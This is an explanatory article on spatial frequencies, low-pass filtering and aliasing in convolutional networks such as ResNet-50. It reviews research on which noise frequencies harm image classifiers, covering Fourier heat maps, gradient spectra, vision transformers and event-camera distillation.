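# High-frequency noise in convolutional networks, and whether low-pass filtering makes them more robust

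## What are image frequencies, low-pass filters and aliasing?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the pixels and passing the results through many more layers of the same kind. ResNet, a family of these networks that Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2016, is widely used and is a standard test subject in robustness research.

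Faint grain, like that produced by a camera sensor in poor light, hardly troubles a person looking at a photograph, but it can change the label that a convolutional network such as ResNet assigns. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) begin by observing that people cope with snow, blur, pixelation and unfamiliar mixtures of these, while the classifiers of the time did not. They cite experiments by Dodge and Karam in which people outperformed convolutional networks on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had been trained on noise or blur.

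Much of the explanation depends on how fine the grain is. Spatial frequency measures this fineness exactly, and we need this measure to understand the usual remedy, which is to blur a network's internal maps before shrinking them.

### An image as a sum of waves

Any row of pixels equals a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, each with its own strength and its own starting point, or phase. The same holds in two dimensions, where the waves look like corrugated iron and may run in any direction. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds the strengths and phases. For an image of N × N pixels with brightness x(m, n), it computes

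x̂(u, v) = (1/N) Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

with the sum running over all pixels. Here u and v count the full cycles that a wave makes across the width and the height. Each x̂(u, v) is a complex number whose size gives the amplitude of the wave and whose angle gives the phase. The squared size is the power. Nothing gets lost on the way, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly.

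Images and internal maps come in different sizes, so it helps to measure frequency per pixel, as ω = 2πu/N, instead of in cycles per image. A wave at ω = 0 is constant, one at π/2 repeats every four pixels, and one at π alternates from each pixel to the next. A pixel grid can't represent a finer wave, because a cycle needs at least two pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, π corresponds to 112 cycles. Each wave has one frequency along each axis. A frequency of π along one axis and zero along the other gives stripes one pixel wide, while π along both gives a checkerboard of single pixels. Broad patches of tone have frequencies near zero, fine texture and grain have frequencies near π, and sharp edges contain frequencies across the whole range.

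### Photographs and white noise

Photographs carry most of their power at low frequencies. Field (1987) showed this with six scenes from England and Greece, without buildings or roads, digitised at 256 × 256 pixels. Amplitude, averaged over all directions, fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the distance from zero frequency, so power fell roughly as 1/f². A photograph therefore has about a hundredth of the power at ten times the frequency. Field called this a rough average, and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. He argued that if the contrast energy of a scene does not depend on viewing distance, every octave (a doubling of frequency) must hold equal energy. The area that an octave covers on the frequency plane grows as f², so the power at each point has to fall as 1/f².

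Later measurements mostly agree, though the exponent varies. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, reviewed values typically near 2 and said the cause was debated, with explanations including scale invariance, edges and the distribution of object sizes. Esteves and Makadia (2026), in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, also give about 2 as typical. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found a steeper fall, close to 1/f³, in greyscale 96 × 96 pixel photographs from the STL-10 dataset. The spectrum is least trustworthy at the highest frequencies, where *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) attributes its shape to camera calibration, optical blur and post-processing, regardless of the scene.

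White noise, by contrast, adds an independent random value to every pixel, so its expected power is the same at every frequency. Gaussian noise, the most common test case, is white noise with values drawn from a bell curve.

*A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva et al., 2025) calculates a signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency by dividing the variance of the image's component by that of the noise. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to undo the gradual addition of white noise, and the paper shows that this noise overwhelms high frequencies first. If the image's variance falls as 1/f² and the noise's variance is the same at every frequency, the ratio also falls as 1/f². *Generate the Forest before the Trees* (2025) uses the term "hinge frequency" for the point where the noise becomes as strong as the image.

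Very faint noise may be weaker than the image at every frequency. Summing an exact 1/f² spectrum over a 224-pixel image shows that noise matches the image at π, the highest frequency along each axis, only when its standard deviation reaches about a third of the image's. With a 1/f³ spectrum, about a sixteenth is enough. The common claim that noise outweighs the image at high frequencies therefore holds for strong noise, and for weak noise on images with a steep spectrum. For the faintest noise, it is safer to claim only that the signal-to-noise ratio is lowest at high frequencies.

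### Low-pass filters

Convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood: y(n) = Σ h(k) x(n − k), where the weights h form the kernel. A pure wave that goes through a convolution comes out as a wave of the same frequency, rescaled and perhaps shifted, because adding shifted copies of a wave cannot produce a new frequency. Convolution therefore acts on every frequency separately, as a multiplication:

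ŷ(ω) = H(ω) · x̂(ω), with H(ω) = Σ h(k) e^(−iωk).

H is the frequency response of the kernel. (The identity is exact if the kernel wraps round at the edges of the image.)

A low-pass filter has a response near 1 at low frequencies and near 0 at high ones. The simplest averages two neighbouring values, with kernel (1, 1)/2. At ω = 0 the neighbours are equal, so averaging changes nothing. At ω = π they are +1 and −1, so they cancel. In between, the size of the response is |1 + e^(−iω)|/2 = cos(ω/2). The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 is equivalent to applying this average twice, so its response is cos²(ω/2). The wider kernel (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 is equivalent to applying it four times, which gives cos⁴(ω/2). Zhang (2019) tests all three in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. For images, the kernel is applied along both axes and the two responses multiply.

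The share of a wave's amplitude that each kernel lets through along one axis is as follows.

| Frequency | (1, 1)/2 | (1, 2, 1)/4 | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2π | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.4π | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.5π | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8π | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these has a sharp cut-off. An ideal low-pass filter would leave every frequency below a chosen point unchanged and remove every frequency above it, but *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) points out that its kernel would have to be as wide as the input. Short kernels have a gradual cut-off, so a practical blur always lets through some frequencies it should remove and weakens some it should keep. A kernel with a single weight cannot act as a low-pass filter, because it rescales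 every frequency by the same factor.

### Aliasing

Downsampling by two keeps every second value in each direction, so the smaller grid can represent fewer frequencies. By the sampling theorem, as stated in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), this is safe only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. On the scale from 0 to π, a map should therefore contain no frequencies above π/2 before downsampling by two.

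A wave above that limit turns into a lower-frequency wave, an error called aliasing. For example, keeping only the even positions, n = 2m, in a row of values cos(0.8πn) leaves cos(1.6πm). Since m is a whole number and the cosine repeats every 2π, cos(1.6πm) = cos(2πm − 1.6πm) = cos(0.4πm). Either formula gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1 and so on. A smoother wave at 0.2π on the original grid would have left exactly the same values, so later layers cannot distinguish the two.

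Keeping every second position turns a frequency ω between π/2 and π into 2π − 2ω, so the finest detail becomes the coarsest. A wave at π that alternates between +1 and −1 becomes a constant +1 or −1, depending on which positions are kept.

Blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 before downsampling would have cut the false wave in the example to about a tenth of its strength. The same kernel also weakens a real wave at 0.4π by about a third, even though the smaller grid could have represented that wave accurately.

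This folding affects white noise far more than photographs. The region where both frequencies are below π/2 covers a quarter of the frequency plane, so three quarters of the noise power lies outside it. For a 224×224 image with an exact 1/f² power spectrum, only about 13% of the variance lies outside.

### Where a ResNet downsamples

ResNet-50, the version with 50 layers of weights, usually takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each layer outputs many feature maps, which are grids of values, one per channel. The first part of the network, the stem, applies 7 × 7 filters at every second position and then max pooling, which reduces the maps to 56 × 56. Four stages of residual blocks follow, with maps of 56, 28, 14 and 7 values a side. In each block, a skip connection adds the block's input to the output of its filters. After most convolutions, a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Global average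 pooling then reduces each 7 × 7 map to its mean, and a last layer turns the means into class scores.

That makes five halvings, and none of them includes a fixed blur. A strided convolution computes its weighted sum only at every second position, which gives the same result as computing it at every position and then discarding every second value. Zhang splits max pooling in the same way, into taking the largest value in a small window at every position and then discarding values. In his example, pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but pooling the same row shifted by one place gives 1, 1, 1, 1. His BlurPool layer adds a blur before the discarding step.

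In principle, a network could learn the missing blur during training, since its filter weights can become low-pass. Vasconcelos and colleagues find that this depends on the layer. The 7 × 7 filters in the stem are large enough to learn it. But the skip connections that halve resolution use 1 × 1 filters, which cannot blur because they have only one weight per input channel, and then drop three of every four positions.

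Unlike convolution, ReLU creates new frequencies. Setting the negative half of a wave at 0.3π to zero produces, among others, a component at 0.6π, which the next halving of resolution will fold. Global average pooling is a very severe low-pass filter because it keeps only the zero-frequency part of a map, its mean, but it comes too late to undo the folding, which may already have moved noise to low frequencies.

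The network can still use fine texture even though its final maps are small. If a filter responds to thin stripes, applying ReLU and some averaging to its output gives a smooth map of where the stripes are.

### How researchers score robustness

Common corruptions are types of image damage that occur without any intent to deceive. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 of them, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Companion sets do the same for the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

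The corruption error for one type of damage is the network's error rate summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older reference network. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Under Gaussian noise that ratio rose to 80%, so ResNet-50 lost much of its lead but still made fewer errors than AlexNet. Because mCE mixes general accuracy with resistance to damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which counts only the increase in each network's error rate over its rate on clean images.

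An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make a particular model err. It tests the model's worst case within a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas corruptions test an average case. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbation in one step. It calculates the gradient, which is how the model's loss (a measure of its error) depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind, recalculating the gradient each time and bringing the image back within the permitted distance from the original whenever it goes beyond it. This generally makes PGD the stronger attack.

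## At which frequencies does noise hurt convolutional networks most?

ImageNet-C measures a network's accuracy on whole corruptions, most of which mix many frequencies. White noise covers all frequencies equally, so a drop in accuracy under it doesn't show which frequencies caused the errors. Some researchers add noise at a single frequency, or in a narrow band, and count the errors. Others use the network's gradient to calculate which frequencies its output responds to. The frequencies at which a network is weakest depend on its training images and training method, and whether they count as high depends on where "high" begins. The results therefore only partly support the usual summary that convolutional networks are weak against high-frequency noise.

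### One wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks with one wave at a time. For each cell (i, j) of the frequency plane they construct a wave pattern U(i, j) that contains only that frequency. They scale it to norm 1, meaning that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. Each test image X then becomes

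X̃ = X + r · v · U(i, j),

where v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random, chosen separately for each colour channel. The network's error rate on these images gives the colour of cell (i, j) in a chart, the Fourier heat map. Zero frequency lies at the centre of the chart and π at its edges. Because v is the same for every cell, every wave has the same energy.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, which classified 96.3% of clean test images correctly. They set the norm v to 4 and averaged over 1,000 images. Over 32 × 32 pixels, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.125 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 32 of 255 grey levels. With ordinary training, the network was highly sensitive to such waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues drew the same kind of chart for CIFAR-10 in *AugMix*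 (2020). Their baseline's error rate exceeded 80% at high frequencies, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten categories.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and v = 15.7, the change is smaller, about 18 grey levels. Some of these waves still reduced accuracy from 76.2% on clean images to below 30%. At v = 24, certain waves reduced it to below 10%, although people could still recognise the photographs. Yin and colleagues point out that this is a simple attack because it requires no knowledge of the network.

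They describe the ImageNet network, like the CIFAR-10 one, as highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. But their main ImageNet chart shows only the central 63 × 63 cells out of 224 × 224, so it stops at 31 cycles per image, or about 0.28π. The network becomes sensitive well below that point, at frequencies few people would call high. Another chart, which covers the whole frequency plane at v = 40, shows an error rate of at least 95% in a large area around the centre. The ImageNet charts therefore give no reason to think that the finest-grained noise, near π, does the most harm.

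### Training on noise moves the weak spot

Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both change the heat map a great deal. Gaussian noise training adds white noise of random strength to every training image. Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions that an attack such as PGD has perturbed. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that both methods made the network far more robust at the higher frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest, shrinking the area of low error at the centre of the heat map. On ImageNet, where they tested only Gaussian noise training, the heat map changed in the same way.

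They confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with random noise instead of single waves. They filtered Gaussian noise to keep only a square of frequencies, centred on either zero or the highest frequency, and then rescaled it to norm 8. In the narrowest low band, which contains waves of at most one cycle across the image, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks. In the high bands, both of those networks did far better than the ordinary one.

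Real corruptions show the same trade-off. Yin and colleagues subtracted clean images from corrupted ones and averaged the spectrum of the difference. Relative to photographs, noise and many blurs change mostly high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast change mostly low ones. The table gives some of the accuracies they reported on CIFAR-10-C, in percent, averaged over the five severities. The last two columns are for a network with a low-pass filter in front of it and for one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

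| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter on input | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
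| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Gaussian noise training raises accuracy by about 25 points or more on the two kinds of noise in the table, but lowers it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 17 points on fog, 5 on contrast and 9 on clean images. The loss can be much larger at the most severe contrast setting, where adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% in earlier work by Ford and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite. On ImageNet, Gaussian noise training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% under fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% under reduced contrast.

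These losses look worse in mean corruption error than in average accuracy. Yin and colleagues calculate mean corruption error relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, so the ordinary network scores 100. Gaussian noise training scores 98, hardly an improvement, and adversarial training scores 108. With Gaussian noise training, the error rate rises by a factor of 2.4 on contrast and 2.8 on fog, which cancels most of the gains on other corruptions.

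The low-pass column suggests that a network trained on noise is robust only partly because it ignores high frequencies. The filter keeps the central 15 × 15 cells of the 32 × 32 frequency plane, up to about 0.44π, and so removes 78% of the energy of white noise. Shot noise also has a flat spectrum, because it is independent from pixel to pixel, yet the filter raised accuracy under shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for training on noise.

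On ImageNet, the filter keeps frequencies up to about 0.2π along each axis, which contain only 4% of the noise energy. Under Gaussian noise, the filtered network's accuracy still fell from 70.8% to 49.0%, a loss of 22 points, compared with 31 for the ordinary network. A little low-frequency noise can evidently do a lot of harm, at least to a network that sees only low frequencies. Training on noise probably also teaches a network to cope with noise in the frequencies it keeps.

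A high-pass filter had roughly the opposite effect. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used one that removes little more than the mean brightness and waves running exactly along one axis. It raised accuracy on fog to 64.6% and on contrast to 49.1%, and lowered it on Gaussian noise to 39.8%. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, especially the high-frequency ones.

Yin and colleagues report a clear failure of the frequency account. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but did worse than the ordinary network on actual fog. Its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary network, at the mildest severity, and 46.3%, compared with 74.3%, at the strongest. Matching the spectrum of a corruption is therefore not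 enough to protect against it. Random noise with the same spectrum as fog does not reproduce the structure of its smooth haze.

Yin and colleagues suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. When they trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered photographs, accuracy fell much faster when the filter removed low frequencies. Networks still reached over 30% accuracy on low-frequency images that looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% on high-frequency images whose fine detail people could barely see.

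More varied training avoided most of this trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, and training with the remaining ones improved accuracy on every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation, with an mCE of 64. The heat map for this network shows that it still did worse than the ordinary one at some frequencies. They also trained on all the available corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was 90.2% on contrast and 90.6% on fog, so a network that handles noise well can also handle these two corruptions.

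### What the gradient predicts

A heat map requires a full pass over the test images for each of its cells. Band-limited noise is cheaper because it covers many cells at once. Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, produce it with a recipe that they take from Shao and colleagues:

x_noise = x + F⁻¹(F(δ) ⊙ M).

δ is Gaussian noise with the same dimensions as the image, F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse. M is a mask that is 1 inside the chosen band and 0 outside it, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. The noise added to the image is therefore white noise with every frequency outside the band removed. Measuring the network's accuracy for successive bands gives a curve of accuracy against frequency.

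For weak noise, a short calculation gives the result in advance. Take one logit z, the score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and let g be the gradient of z with respect to the pixels. If the added noise n is small, the network is nearly linear over that distance, so

z(x + n) − z(x) ≈ g · n.

Write P for the operation of deleting every frequency outside the band, so that n = Pδ. As long as the mask treats each wave and its mirror image alike, P can move from one side of the product to the other: g · Pδ = (Pg) · δ. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of independent pixel values. If each has variance σ², then

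Var[z(x + n)] ≈ σ² · Σ |ĝ(u, v)|², summed over the cells in the band,

where ĝ is the Fourier transform of the gradient, with the 1/N scaling used for images above. The variance of the logit equals the variance of the noise times the energy of the gradient in that band. What decides the label is the gap between the highest logit and its rivals, and the same formula applies to a gap if g is the gradient of the gap. Noise in a band where g has a lot of energy spreads the gap more widely and so reverses it more often.

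The formula also shows how the methods differ. Noise that isn't rescaled, as in Park and Kim's recipe, measures the *sum* of the gradient's energy over the band. Rescaling the noise to a fixed norm, as Yin and colleagues did, spreads a fixed amount of noise energy over the band's cells, so the result depends on the gradient's *average* energy per cell. A single wave of norm v gives v² · |ĝ(u, v)|², averaged over the wave's possible positions. For weak waves, the Fourier heat map therefore shows the gradient's spectrum.

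Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure sensitivity without adding noise. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an image, average it over the colour channels and take its Fourier transform. They then group the transform's cells into rings by distance from zero frequency, excluding the zero-frequency cell, and calculate each ring's share of the total power. Finally, they average these shares over 1,000 validation images.

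This differs from the formula in three ways. The gradient of the loss is a weighted mixture of the gradients of all the logits. Averaging over colours discards patterns that cancel between channels. Dividing by the total means that two networks can have identical curves even if one reacts ten times as strongly to noise.

Summing over rings also affects the curve, because outer rings contain more cells. If the gradient had the same energy in every cell, the curve would still rise in proportion to frequency until the rings reached the edge of the plane. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that standard ImageNet networks respond to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Because the number of cells per ring is still growing at that peak, the energy per cell must already be falling. Measured one wave at a time, as in a heat map, these networks are therefore most sensitive somewhere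 below the middle of the range.

This may not carry over to noise of realistic strength, such as the waves of Yin and colleagues, because a network need not remain linear over a change of 32 grey levels. The best evidence on this comes from Krishnamachari and colleagues, who added a penalty to the training loss that pushed the gradient's energy into low, middle or high frequencies, or spread it over all of them, and then tested the networks with single-frequency noise. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the network with a low-frequency gradient became most sensitive to low-frequency noise and the one with a mid-frequency gradient to mid-frequency noise. So the gradient predicts at least which frequencies hurt a network most. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency penalty also reduced clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1%.

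Their measurements of the effect of training also match the heat maps. The gradients of adversarially trained networks were concentrated at low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested. Training with Gaussian noise also shifted the gradients toward low frequencies, but only slightly.

Adversarial perturbations follow the same pattern, as expected of gradient-based attacks. Yin and colleagues ran PGD against their CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbations for the ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which gives them a larger share of high frequencies than photographs have. The perturbations for the adversarially trained network lay mostly at low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that a perturbation's spectrum closely resembles that of the attacked network's gradient.

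### The weak band of ResNet-50

Park and Kim applied band-limited noise to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and concluded that high-frequency noise significantly impairs accuracy. They report in an appendix that the network is particularly vulnerable near 0.3π, where a wave repeats every six or seven pixels, and robust from 0.6π to 0.8π, where a wave repeats about every three. This fits their conclusion because they count everything from 0.3π upwards as high frequency, but a reader who takes "high-frequency noise" to mean grain at the scale of single pixels will misjudge where the network is weakest.

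This shape could come from the noise instead of the network if some bands received more energy than others. Park and Kim give the mask a width of 0.1π, but their formula doesn't specify the mask's shape or equalise the energy across bands. If the mask is a ring around zero frequency, with radius ρ and width w, its area is 2πρw. In a 224-pixel image, a ring of width 0.1π then contains about 1,600 cells at 0.2π and about 6,300 at 0.8π, so white noise has four times as much energy in the ring at 0.8π. A square ring, with an area of 8ρw, gives the same factor of four. The bands would receive equal energy only if the mask's area stayed constant, as with a small window that moves outwards.

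If the noise is filtered with ring-shaped masks and not rescaled, a network that is equally sensitive to every wave would still appear to do worse at higher frequencies. The standard deviation of its logits would double as the frequency rises from 0.2π to 0.8π. Part of any apparent weakness at high frequencies could therefore be an artefact of the test.

Differences in noise energy cannot explain the weak spot near 0.3π. A ring at 0.7π has 2.3 times the energy of a ring at 0.3π, yet noise at 0.7π did less harm, so equalising the energy would sharpen the contrast. If the mask had a constant area, the curve would need no correction. The finding holds either way, and it fits the ImageNet heat maps of Yin and colleagues, where the damage was already severe below 0.28π.

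Park and Kim's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that 3 × 3 convolutions average out any wave with a period shorter than the filter. The arithmetic works for a plain average of three neighbours, whose frequency response, (1 + 2 cos ω)/3, falls from 0.73 at 0.3π to zero at 0.67π, in the middle of the robust range. The response returns to a third in size at π, so such an average would also let through some of the highest-frequency noise. But a network learns its filter weights, which need not form an average, and ResNet-50 begins with 7 × 7 filters, not 3 × 3 ones.

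### How vision transformers compare

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and mixes them by self-attention, which replaces each patch's values with a weighted average over other patches, using positive weights that depend on the image. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) uses the same noise recipe, with a window of 0.1π, to compare a ViT with a ResNet. The ResNet lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise, while the ViT was robust to it but vulnerable to low-frequency noise.

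Unequal energy between bands is less of a problem when comparing the two networks. Both face the same kind of noise at any given frequency, so a difference between them there is real whatever the shape of the mask. If the masks were rings, the ViT was also weakest where the noise had the least energy, which makes its low-frequency weakness more convincing. Only the steepness of each network's curve remains in doubt.

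Park and Kim link the difference to how the layers change their feature maps. They took the Fourier transform of the maps at successive depths and compared the amplitude at frequency π with that at zero. Self-attention layers nearly always reduced the high frequencies, except early in the network. The ResNet's convolutions amplified them, which seems to conflict with the idea in Park and Kim's earlier paper that convolutions average fine noise away.

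With the gradient measure, however, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a ViT trained on ImageNet responds to both middle and high frequencies, while the response of convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 tapers off at high frequencies. This need not contradict the noise test, because the gradient curves show only how a network's sensitivity is distributed across frequencies. A ViT could have a large share of its gradient at high frequencies and still react weakly to noise there if its gradient is small overall. The two groups also tested different trained networks. Until someone measures both quantities on one ViT, the noise curves are the only evidence that transformers resist high-frequency noise.

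### CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet

The frequencies at which noise hurts a network most depend at least as much on the training images as on the architecture. Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, used heat maps to show that a network trained on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to high frequencies, while one trained on SVHN was not. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same difference with both of their methods. In a ResNet-50 with standard training, the gradient had most of its energy at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN. Single-frequency noise caused the most errors at medium to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to medium frequencies on SVHN.

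This rules out the simplest explanation of the heat maps, that convolution by itself makes a network vulnerable to fine noise. Both datasets consist of 32 × 32 colour images in ten categories, and the architecture was the same. Presumably low frequencies are enough to recognise a digit, whereas telling a cat from a dog at this size takes finer detail. Explaining why networks come to depend on such detail requires looking at training as well as data.

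Image size also makes results from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet hard to compare. The highest frequency, π, is 16 cycles across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, but 16 cycles across a 224-pixel ImageNet image is only 0.14π. If an object fills the frame in both, the outlines and markings that lie near π on CIFAR-10 lie near the bottom of the range on ImageNet. High-frequency noise therefore obscures the object's main features on CIFAR-10, but much finer texture on ImageNet.

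Filtering experiments by Krishnamachari and colleagues fit this. They removed all frequencies above a given radius from the test images, without retraining the networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 18.6% with a cut-off of about 0.3π, while accuracy on 25 ImageNet categories fell only from 84.6% to 77.2% with a cut-off of about 0.33π. Removing a frequency is a different test from adding noise to it, and the ImageNet task had fewer categories than usual. Even so, a gap this large suggests that heat maps from small images should not be applied to large ones. The familiar charts with errors above 80% throughout the high frequencies come from CIFAR-10.

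### Networks that learn from event-camera data

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, September 2026) measures the effect of noise at the highest frequencies on ImageNet and shows how much training can change it. The paper uses event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel and capture contours more reliably than texture. A ResNet-34, the teacher, first learned to classify event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. A second ResNet-34 then trained on the ordinary photographs, partly from the correct labels and partly by distillation, which means matching the teacher's output probabilities.

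They tested the resulting network with band-limited noise centred at 0.95π, close to the highest frequency an image can contain. For comparison, they trained the same architecture in several other ways. Two also used distillation, one with a teacher that saw only edge maps and the other with a teacher that saw simulated event data, made by subtracting two slightly shifted versions of a photograph. Another, stylised training, added copies of the photographs in the styles of paintings. The table gives accuracies in percent and drops in percentage points.

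| Training | Clean images | Noise at 0.95π | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 44.3 | 29.6 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 57.5 | 12.2 |
| Event teacher only | 53.5 | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Edge-map teacher and labels | 71.1 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| Imitation-event teacher and labels | 71.8 | 61.1 | 10.7 |
| Gaussian noise training | 74.4 | 58.2 | 16.2 |
| Stylised training | 72.2 | 61.8 | 10.4 |
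| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 64.5 | 1.5 |

Park and Kim's robust range ends at 0.8π, and the ordinary network's loss of 30 points shows that a ResNet is clearly not robust at 0.95π. We can't tell from these results whether noise at 0.95π is worse than noise at 0.3π, because the two tests use different networks and a ring at 0.95π would contain about three times as much noise energy as one at 0.3π.

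Distillation from event data cuts the accuracy lost to high-frequency noise by more than half, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. Kihara and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift from fine texture towards contours, but the comparisons make that explanation less certain. The edge-map teacher was given only contours, and its student did better than the ordinary network on sketches. Yet that student is the only network in the table that noise at 0.95π hurt more than the ordinary one. Edges contain high frequencies, which may be why learning to detect them does not protect against fine noise. Imitation events, stylised images and adversarial training all reduced the drop by more than real events did. Kihara and colleagues accordingly claim only that their network was the only one to also improve on changed colours, sketches and transfer to other datasets, not that robustness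 to high frequencies requires event data.

A small drop in accuracy can also make a network look more robust than it is if its clean accuracy is low. The student that learned from the event teacher alone lost only 7.7 points, but under noise it was barely more accurate than the ordinary network. When Kihara and colleagues used a longer and stronger training recipe, the ordinary network reached 75.9% on clean images and lost 25.3 points to the noise, while the event-distilled one reached 70.8% and lost 21.1. That left them at about 51% and 50% under noise, so the distilled network was no longer the more accurate of the two, despite its smaller drop.

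## Why do convolutional networks depend on high frequencies?

Noise changes a network's output only at frequencies the network responds to. Researchers have proposed three reasons why networks trained on photographs respond to fine detail: the detail helps predict the label, small convolutional filters bias networks towards it, and downsampling shifts it to lower frequencies. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and SVHN shows that the filters can't be the whole cause.

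### Fine detail helps to predict the label

Ordinary training rewards correct answers, so it does not penalize a network for using fine detail that improves its guesses. Haohan Wang and colleagues made this argument in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues credit that paper with showing that the best convolutional networks need high-frequency features to do well on new images. In *Absum* (2019), Kanai, Ida and colleagues describe a related finding by Jo and Bengio (2017) and by Wang's group that networks misclassify low-pass filtered images. Wang's group concluded that sensitivity to high frequencies contributes to clean accuracy, so removing it would reduce that accuracy.

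A network might fail on blurred images merely because it has never seen any. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by both training and testing their networks on filtered photographs. The networks that saw only fine detail still learned to classify, so fine detail contains information about the label.

Some high-frequency detail in an image has nothing to do with the object. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a model that learned to tell which large image collection a picture came from. When trained on greyscale images containing only high frequencies, it was right 79.2% of the time. Low frequencies also gave high accuracy, so cues to an image's source exist across the spectrum, but a network that uses fine detail will pick up at least some of them.

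Geirhos and colleagues (2019) reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than on shape. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, looked for the frequencies behind this preference. They trained VGG11, a plain convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet categories. They then froze the network and learned a mask, a multiplier for each frequency of the input, with a penalty that pushed the multipliers towards zero as long as the network's loss stayed the same.

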